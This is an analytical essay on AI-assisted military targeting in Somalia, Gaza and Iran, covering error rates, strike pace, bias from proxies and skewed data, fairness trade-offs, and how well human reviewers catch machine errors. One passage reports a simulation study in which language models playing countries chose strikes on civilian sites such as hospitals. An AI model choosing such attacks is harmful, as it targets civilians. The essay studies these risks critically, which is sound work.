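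US policy also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike. The changes began before December 2017, so some of the "before" strikes may also have been made under the looser rules, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

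The casualty counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command maintained that its operations in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, probably because it counts all alleged US strikes, while the older estimate covers only declared or likely ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a change in how researchers looked for harm could explain some of the difference between the two periods.

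These objections do not undermine Shabibi's main conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and The Intercept says that conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon discloses so little. Maven's maker, Palantir, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures do not support that claim either.

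### The comparison with human targeting

An error rate of 10 per cent should be compared with that of people, who also choose the wrong targets, even when they have far more than 20 seconds to decide. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car by drone for about eight hours, concluded that he was preparing a bomb attack for Islamic State and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Kabul strike accounted for most of the 12 civilian deaths in 2021 for which the Pentagon accepted responsibility (Airwars, 2022).

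Crews have sometimes rejected correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. One of the officers who used Lavender said that in the weeks after 7 October he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

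Better detection could also save people directly. A model that detects a child in a courtyard whom a tired analyst missed gives the commander a reason to wait. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the IDF had made a similar claim for Gospel and that critics called the system unproven at best. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who wants Western armies to adopt AI, told Dwoskin that it was a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

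These examples prove that humans make targeting errors, but not that their error rate is higher than a machine's. It can even be hard to tell whether a mistaken strike resulted from human or machine error. In April 2018, a drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her child, the two casualties that the US command acknowledged there. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. Maven had reached Somalia four months earlier, and the public does not know whether it played any part in the strike.

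#### Evidence of a net reduction

To test whether AI reduces errors, an armed force could randomly assign candidate targets to teams with and without the software. Investigators who did not know which team had handled a target would then establish what it really was. Random assignment matters because a force might otherwise use AI mostly for the easy cases. The force could run this trial on old files without attacking anyone. A good result would not show how the force used the software in war, so it would also have to record the use of AI in every real strike and have someone look for civilian harm on the ground.

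To detect a fall in the share of strikes that harm civilians from 1 in 5 to 1 in 7, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 680 strikes that used AI and 680 that did not. The Somali data contain only 217 strikes in total, but the war on Iran has involved many thousands, so enough strikes have occurred. Researchers lack a record of which strikes used AI and whom they killed. In Somalia that record is getting worse. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the US command for Africa has acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026, but the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

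#### Whether speed cancels the gain

Civilian deaths could rise even with a proven fall in the error rate. Suppose people working alone choose the wrong target 10 per cent of the time and people with AI do so 5 per cent of the time. By the formula given earlier, total civilian deaths rise if the number of strikes grows by more than a factor of (0.10 + *k*) / (0.05 + *k*), where *k* is again the number of bystanders killed per strike.

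| Bystanders killed per strike | Increase in strikes that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4% |

If strikes kill no bystanders, halving the error rate allows twice as many strikes without increasing civilian deaths. If each strike kills two bystanders, the same halving does not offset even a 3 per cent increase in strikes. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the pace of US strikes. If the force kept up that pace for as long as it would have kept up the old one, the error rate would have to fall by nine tenths to prevent a rise in civilian deaths, even if no bystanders were killed.

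Defenders can object that a total over a fixed period is the wrong measure, because faster strikes may end a war sooner. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made this argument to Dwoskin, predicting shorter wars with fewer casualties. The objection is fair in principle, so the comparison should cover the whole war. So far, the war on Iran has not supported the argument. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that fighting continued almost nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

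Speed is least dangerous when commanders have a fixed set of targets and use the software to check each one better or reach it sooner. The number of strikes then stays roughly the same, and a lower error rate saves lives. In Gaza the software also supplied new targets. Dwoskin reports that the IDF turned to Gospel when its existing list ran low, so that the bombing could continue at the same pace. Lavender's users said that commanders shouted for more targets and that officers lowered the threshold to supply them, adding low-ranking people whom one user called "garbage targets".

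## How biased data and indirect signs of combatant status mislead targeting

A system that wrongly flags about 1 per cent of civilians overall may flag far more in some communities and almost none in others. Bias is error that falls systematically on some people or places, unlike random error, which is equally likely to affect any civilian. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) points out that engineers also use the word neutrally, as in saying that a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London. States that raise bias in arms-control talks are worried about unfair treatment of people because of traits such as sex or ethnicity.

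If a system wrongly flags 50 people (0.5 per cent) in one group of 10,000 civilians and 200 (2 per cent) in another, its overall accuracy for the 20,000 is still 98.75 per cent. If those 250 errors fell at random, each group would have about 125. Chance alone would rarely take either number below 103 or above 147, so something other than chance must explain why the second group's risk is four times as high.

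### How bias gets into the data

Uneven surveillance can bias targeting data. Suppose two districts each have 100 fighters, but drones and phone intercepts cover one district four times as heavily, so analysts identify 40 fighters there and 10 in the other. A model trained on those records will treat living in the first district as a sign of being a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun note that a data set can record past targets accurately and still be biased, because it also reflects where the armed force chose to look.

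Civilian image collections are uneven too. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million internet images that developers have used widely to train image recognition. Over half its images came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3 per cent from China and India. Software trained on it labelled a white woman in a wedding dress a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari "performance art". A military system could similarly mislabel buildings if its developers used Western churches as the model for places of worship.

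Someone then has to label the data, and the labelling rule can be biased even if everyone applies it carefully. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's method for counting drone casualties "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". The Intercept (2014) recounts that the only exceptions were men whom explicit intelligence proved innocent after their deaths. One official objected, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." The administration used this method to count the dead, not to select targets. But if developers used such counts as training labels, a strike that killed seven military-age men, three of them fighters and four of them farmers, would give the model seven examples of combatants.

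Chandler expects data from the war in Afghanistan to have a similar effect, teaching a model that men of military age are potential targets and that women and children are not. Deleting age and sex from the files would not necessarily help, because clothing, phone habits and travel patterns can reveal both.

### Indirect signs of combatant status

No sensor can detect whether someone belongs to an armed group that wears no uniform. Developers therefore have to use indirect signs, or proxies, such as whom people phone, where they go, how old they are and whether they carry a weapon. A sign is useful only if it is more common among fighters than among the civilians the system is screening.

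*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which a system might treat as a sign of an enemy although many migrant workers use them. Suppose that 60 per cent of fighters use the cards, compared with 20 per cent of civilians. Finding a card then triples the odds that its owner is a fighter. But if 60 per cent of migrant workers also use them, a migrant worker with a card is no more likely to be a fighter than one without, and a system that applies the general rule will wrongly triple the odds for those who have one.

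Several weak signs can add up to a high score. Suppose 2 per cent of people in every group are fighters, which is odds of 1 to 49. Migrant workers may also share lodgings with other young men and change address often. If the system treats each of the three signs as independent evidence that triples the odds, it gives a worker with all three odds of 27 to 49, or a 36 per cent chance of being a fighter. But if the combination is as common among migrant workers as among fighters, the true chance is still 2 per cent.

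Phone contacts can mislead in the same way, since a pharmacist, a taxi driver or a journalist may speak to fighters as part of the job. This overlap may explain why Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence workers when military officers lowered its threshold.

In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, experts give other examples, such as armed men who are hunting or celebrating, and people with disabilities whose shouting or failure to respond looks hostile. A weapon trained to recognise surrender by raised arms may miss other gestures, and developers have few recordings of people surrendering to train it on. Some of the experts thought that the more an assessment relies on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias. People going in and out of a house,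 for example, could be attending a command meeting or a prayer meeting.

Bias can also cause software to undercount the civilians near a target. The Israeli unit that judged occupancy by counting phones missed people who had none, and such people are more common in some areas than others. Suppose software assumes eight phones for every ten residents. In a poor district where only four in ten people have a phone, a building with 40 people in it contains 16 phones, so the software estimates 20 people. A commander would then weigh the attack against half the number of people actually at risk. An audit of wrongly flagged people would not find this error, because the system did not flag anyone in the building.

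Distribution shift can bias a system that was fair where its developers built it, and war itself changes the population. According to figures cited by SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Displaced families change phones, travel at odd hours and crowd into other people's houses, so their records can resemble those of people in hiding.

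### Why a system cannot be fair in every sense

Better data would remove some of these errors, but a mathematical obstacle would remain. Imagine that the two groups of 10,000 civilians live in separate districts, which also contain different numbers of fighters:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters | 250 | 1,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 200 | 800 |
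| Civilians flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Share of fighters found | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |

The system finds the same share of fighters in both districts, and a flag is equally reliable in both. Civilians in district B are still four times as likely to be on the list. The general relation, given in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), is the earlier precision formula rearranged, with *b* again the base rate and *s* the share of fighters the system finds:

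$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times s$$

If a system has the same precision and *s* in two places but the base rate differs, its false-positive rate must differ too, unless it produces no false positives or finds no fighters.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, civilians should have the same average score in both groups, and so should fighters. (Their own examples concern courts, advertising and medicine.) Call the average score of civilians *x* and that of fighters *y*. In a calibrated group, the average score of everyone equals the base rate, so

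$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1-y) = x$$

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every civilian scores 0 and every fighter scores 1. Imperfect scores can therefore meet all three conditions only when the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can approximately meet the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

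A company that promises an unbiased targeting system therefore has to specify which kind of equality it means. An armed force could raise the threshold in district B until the system flagged only 50 civilians there. If the system then found 500 fighters, its precision in B would be 91 per cent, but it would miss half the fighters instead of a fifth. The force could also equalise the rates by lowering the threshold in district A until the system flagged 200 civilians there, which would endanger 150 more civilians without making anyone safer.

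The dispute over which kind of equality matters began with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants in the data were rearrested. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates to measure fairness.

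Equal precision helps an officer judge how likely a particular person is to be a fighter. Civilians in district B have more reason to care about the false-positive rate, which measures their risk of being wrongly flagged as fighters. The law does not clearly favour either measure. It prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria, in the treatment of prisoners and others in a party's power, but SIPRI reports that states and lawyers have not settled whether this prohibition covers targeting. The duty to take feasible precautions does cover targeting, and an armed force can breach it through negligence.

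The theorem does not justify a large number of errors. If the system found the same fighters but flagged only 10 civilians in district A and 40 in district B, the ratio would still be four to one, but 200 fewer people would be listed by mistake. The figure of 1,000 fighters in district B may also be wrong. If heavy surveillance and loose labelling had inflated it, and the district really had 250 fighters, at least 750 of the 1,000 people flagged there would be civilians, even though precision calculated from the official records would still be 80 per cent.

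### Evidence from simulations and civilian systems

Armed forces keep their operational error data secret, so outsiders cannot measure how biased a fielded targeting system is. SIPRI's study draws on published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Chandler applies findings about civilian AI to military systems because there is little research on those systems. Both studies make a good case that bias could enter a targeting system, but they give no figures for how often it does.

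In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested language models for regional bias in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. For each of three models, Drinkall ran ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, changing only the region.

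| Average per simulation | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian sites | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use sites | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian sites. LLaMA-3.1 did so most often, in two thirds of simulations, and Gemini-2.5 least often, in one sixth. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones.

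The region made no significant difference to the number of strikes on civilian sites (p = 0.763), and the choice of model mattered much more. The region did affect how many strikes two models chose on dual-use sites. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more of these strikes in the Middle East, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

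The experiment ran only ten simulations per model in each region, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias. Drinkall kept the countries anonymous to isolate the effect of region, so the results don't measure bias against a named nation, religion or ethnic group. The list also marked which sites were civilian, so the experiment tested what the models chose to attack, not whether they could recognise a civilian. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

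In conflict monitoring, a model's errors can lean in one direction and vary by country. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) examines models that sort violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon into battles between armed groups and attacks on civilians. It reports that Gemma, a general-purpose model, mistook battles for attacks on civilians at a rate of 11.25 per cent in Nigeria and 18.29 per cent in Cameroon, and never made the opposite mistake. Models specialised for this work had nearly balanced errors. None of the models was choosing targets, and Gemma's mistake is the opposite of mistaking civilians for fighters.

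### The same biases in human analysts

Defenders of AI reply that human analysts are biased too. The rule about military-age men is strong evidence of this, since people wrote it and applied it without neural networks. Expectations can also distort what analysts see. In November 2015, two years before Project Maven reached the field, US forces in Ramadi, Iraq, watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State position and struck the building. A military review found that the object was a child. The New York Times found the case among the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Returning to human analysts would not avoid the conflict between kinds of fairness either, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

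The campaigner Ray Acheson argues in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it, and that small groups of people write the algorithms. Scale is the best argument for this view, because analysts can apply a bad rule only to the people they have time to examine, whereas Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza. But a headquarters can also impose one bad rule on all its analysts, as the practice of counting men as combatants shows.

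Software is easier to test for bias than a human analyst. Testers can submit the same file twice, changing only the person's sex or home district, and see whether the score changes. An analyst might remember the first file or guess the purpose of the test. But an unchanged score doesn't rule out bias, because the rest of the file may still contain phone habits and movements that differ between men and women or between districts.

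### Correction when nobody knows who died

Once developers have measured a bias, they can add missing examples, drop a misleading sign or change a threshold. The specialised conflict-monitoring models suggest that targeted training can help. But developers need correct answers to train and test against, and armed forces often do not know whom they have killed. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq on the ground. Just Security reports that they found one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those civilians were bystanders, but Khan and Gopal attributed many of the deaths to intelligence that had confused civilians with combatants.

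Missing investigations can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50 civilians in district A and 200 in district B, and a force attacks them all. Investigators establish the truth in 40 per cent of the cases in A, which is close to a city with hospitals and reporters, but in only 5 per cent of those in remote B. The records show 20 mistakes in A and 10 in B. Developers who relied on them would make the system more cautious in A, where it made fewer mistakes. If the force also counted unidentified men as combatants, most of the recorded mistakes could disappear. Even a well-investigated death may not lead to a correction in the software, since the US military told Airwars that it could not say whether particular strikes had used AI.

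A force can measure false positives without killing anyone by running the system on people whom investigators have independently confirmed to be civilians and counting how many it flags. If the false positive rate were 0.5 per cent in one group and 2 per cent in another, testers would need about 860 such people from each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. This is feasible, but the force would have to collect phone and movement data on people it knows to be civilians. SIPRI warns that more representative data can mean more surveillance and less privacy.

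The people easiest to confirm as civilians, such as hospital staff, may also differ from those the system most often misidentifies. A migrant worker with a prepaid phone and no fixed address may have nobody to vouch for him, so he is likely to be missing from the test too. Errors about objects are much easier to correct, because testers can usually find out whether a building was a school or a radar station without relying on strike records.

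## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Armed forces usually answer worries about errors and bias in targeting software by saying that a person reviews each nomination before an attack. How much this helps depends on how many of the wrong nominations the person rejects. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors will approve ten wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 20 per cent will approve 80.

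### What the catch rate depends on

To stop a wrong target, a reviewer has to examine it properly, have evidence that reveals the mistake, and be willing to reject it. The catch rate is therefore roughly a product:

$$c = t \times e \times r$$

Here *t* is the share of nominations that reviewers have time to examine, *e* is the share of mistakes that their evidence reveals, and *r* is the share of those revealed mistakes that they reject.

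Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours and a careful check takes ten minutes. They can check 240 of the 1,000 nominations, and they approve the rest unchecked. If their evidence reveals half of the mistakes in the nominations they check, and they reject four out of five of the targets they have reason to doubt, they catch 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.8 of the mistakes, or just under 10 per cent. About 90 of the 100 wrong targets would be approved. With twice as many reviewers, about 81 would be.

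Extra staff and time achieve almost nothing when the reviewer relies on the same faulty data as the machine, because *e* is then close to zero. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the software may nominate it as a target, and a reviewer who checks the same database will see the same wrong entry. Out-of-date intelligence, the likely cause of the strike in Minab, leads to errors of this kind. A reviewer can catch them only by checking a source the software did not use, such as a recent photograph or somebody who knows the street.

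People may also discount independent evidence when they have it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, which accepted a faulty accounting system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, leading to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* adds that once soldiers accept a machine's judgement, they tend to interpret new information as support for it.

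Refusing a target may also be harder than approving it. Ethics Unwrapped quotes the journalist Katrina Manson's report that a "single click" could send a target's coordinates to a weapon. A refusal may take a written explanation and an argument with a commander who wants more targets. Where approval is routine, reviewers may have to defend a refusal rather than an approval. Refusing may then not feel safer, even though psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

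A high catch rate does not prove good judgement. If 100 of 1,000 nominated targets were wrong, a reviewer who rejected half of all nominations at random would catch about 50 wrong targets but also reject about 450 valid ones. Researchers therefore study both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it is better than people's own judgement.

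Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Reviewing the targets the software nominates guards only against wrong advice. If the software fails to mark civilians in a courtyard, an officer who relies on it may never look for them.

### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see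 all the features clearly.

In eight of the nine versions, participants answered and then received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the other version, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as "still undergoing testing". Under both descriptions, the advice was right in four versions and wrong in four.

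Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested. People who were good at the task changed their answers less often. After advice from the AI, those with a perfect score in the practice rounds changed 18 per cent of their answers, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

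Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer on the AI's advice. The rate was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits. The estimate for the top is the least certain because few people scored that high, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right.

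Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Their paper gives switching rates of 0.065 for the cadets and 0.116 for the civilians in its text, but 0.14 and 0.23 in its tables, and does not explain the difference. Counting rounds without advice as unchanged answers would not account for it, because only one round in nine had no advice. The tables probably give the correct share of answers changed after advice, since Horowitz and Kahn's own table also gives 0.23 for their full sample. Either way, cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as civilians.

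The lower set of figures is still useful for comparing types of advice. Cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser was described as well tested and 0.046 when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference (0.117 against 0.114). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust, but it would be that only if the description were true. In the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, and in the field an officer's test report may predate the latest update.

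In the result most relevant to targeting, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap. The estimates cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide, and adjust for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

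They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. They meant to count only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they list 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. So the count seems to include rounds in which it did agree. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then appear to have rejected good advice.

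#### How far the results apply

The two groups differed in more than military education. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing, so the civilians had little reason to stand by their first answers. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72 per cent were male, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were male. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

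The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots made AI far more familiar in that time, which may explain some of the cadets' better knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Nobody in either group was in combat, where a wrong answer could kill someone.

The participants probably did better than reviewers in a headquarters would, for two reasons. They committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. In the easier rounds, they also had all the information they needed to detect a mistake, so *e* was close to 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors caused by a faulty database.

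### Patriot and the Vincennes

Two air-defence accidents have become the standard examples of too much and too little trust in a machine. The US Army's Patriot system can wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically unless somebody stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The unit fired in self-defence and killed both crew members.

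John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. That way, the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

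The safeguard failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would set off. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that human approval also failed in some of the Patriot incidents, when the system waited for approval and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. They and Hawley blame training that relied on "rote drills" and taught crews to trust the system without question.

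In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. He points out that exercises had already shown that Patriot's equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones worked poorly, and nobody had fixed it. Three of the system's 12 engagements in the war involved friendly aircraft. In the third, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile.

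The Navy took the opposite approach with Aegis, the combat system on the USS Vincennes, preferring human decisions. Several sailors helped to identify each aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner took off from a joint civilian and military airfield in Iran. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter.

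Ding's account casts doubt on the common description of this as a crew overriding correct data. The Aegis display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments and work out the trend in their heads or on paper. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had fought unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show the trend.

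It is also possible that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew and matched the old number to a US aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If so, the crew did not distrust the machine, and the error was not a case of algorithm aversion.

In both accidents, people with the authority to stop the attack misunderstood what the system was doing or reporting. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes, where sailors needed a display they could read under pressure. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The missing altitude indicator is a good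 example, although armed forces can still change their training and procedures later, as the Army did with Patriot.

### Why more accurate software can make reviewers less watchful

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

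Reviewers probably miss mistakes partly because they seldom see them. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each target will see a wrong nomination every 12 minutes on average if the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, every two hours if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and every 20 hours if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Each correct nomination makes quick approval look sensible. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent in this way. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of air-defence training described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

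Such complacency can cancel out a modest improvement in the software. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong targets, they approve the other 40. If an update halves the number of wrong targets to 50 but reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of them, they still approve 40. A planner who assumed the old catch rate would expect 20. A larger improvement would still help, because if the update cut the number of wrong targets to ten, reviewers could approve no more than ten even if they caught none.

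Sometimes it is better for people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But that computer measures nearly everything that matters, and everyone agrees what a good launch is. People review targets largely because the software lacks relevant information, such as who has moved into a building since the last photograph.

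### Remedies and the evidence for them

One way to stop reviewers from relying on the machine is to have them judge an image before they see its label. Every participant in both aircraft experiments did this, including the cadets, so there was no comparison group to show how much it helped. It would be harder to arrange in a headquarters, because reviewers can guess that the software has flagged the images they receive. An armed force could mix in unflagged images, but if these made up half of the total, the five reviewers in the earlier example would get through 120 nominations a day instead of 240.

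There is a little more support for showing reviewers how uncertain the machine is. In these experiments' only direct test of a remedy on future officers, the cadets did respond to a statement about how well tested their adviser was. But the statement covered the adviser's general record, not its uncertainty about a particular aircraft. A score for each target might show that uncertainty, if the scores are well calibrated. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

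Warnings alone may not be enough to keep people attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more prominent alerts. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

#### Seeded errors and second reviewers

Neither aircraft experiment tested seeded errors or second reviewers, so the argument for them here relies on arithmetic and past accidents. Seeding means slipping nominations known to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport X-ray software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 46 to 72. Between 28 and 54 of every 100 real mistakes would then get through.

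Seeding the queue with false nominations may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often. If ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, adding 50 false ones raises the share of wrong targets from 1 per cent to nearly 6. But the measured catch rate will be too high if the seeded errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The software must also prevent any seeded target that a reviewer approves from reaching a weapon.

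A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that the available evidence can reveal. Suppose there are 100 wrong targets, the evidence can reveal half of them, and each reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of that half. One reviewer leaves 70 wrong targets, two leave 58 and three leave about 53. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce the number below 50 unless one of them has different evidence. On the Vincennes, more than one member of the crew wrongly reported that the airliner was descending.

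After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its specific approval for every Patriot launch. No more friendly aircraft were shot down, but Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles arrived, because there is often too little time to ask for permission.

#### Limits on pace

If a force attacked only as many targets as its reviewers could examine, *t* would rise to 1. In the earlier example, nominations would fall from 1,000 a day to 240, and the catch rate would rise from about 10 per cent to 40. About 14 wrong targets a day would be approved instead of 90. Most of the reduction comes from making fewer nominations, but a smaller share of the approved targets would also be wrong.

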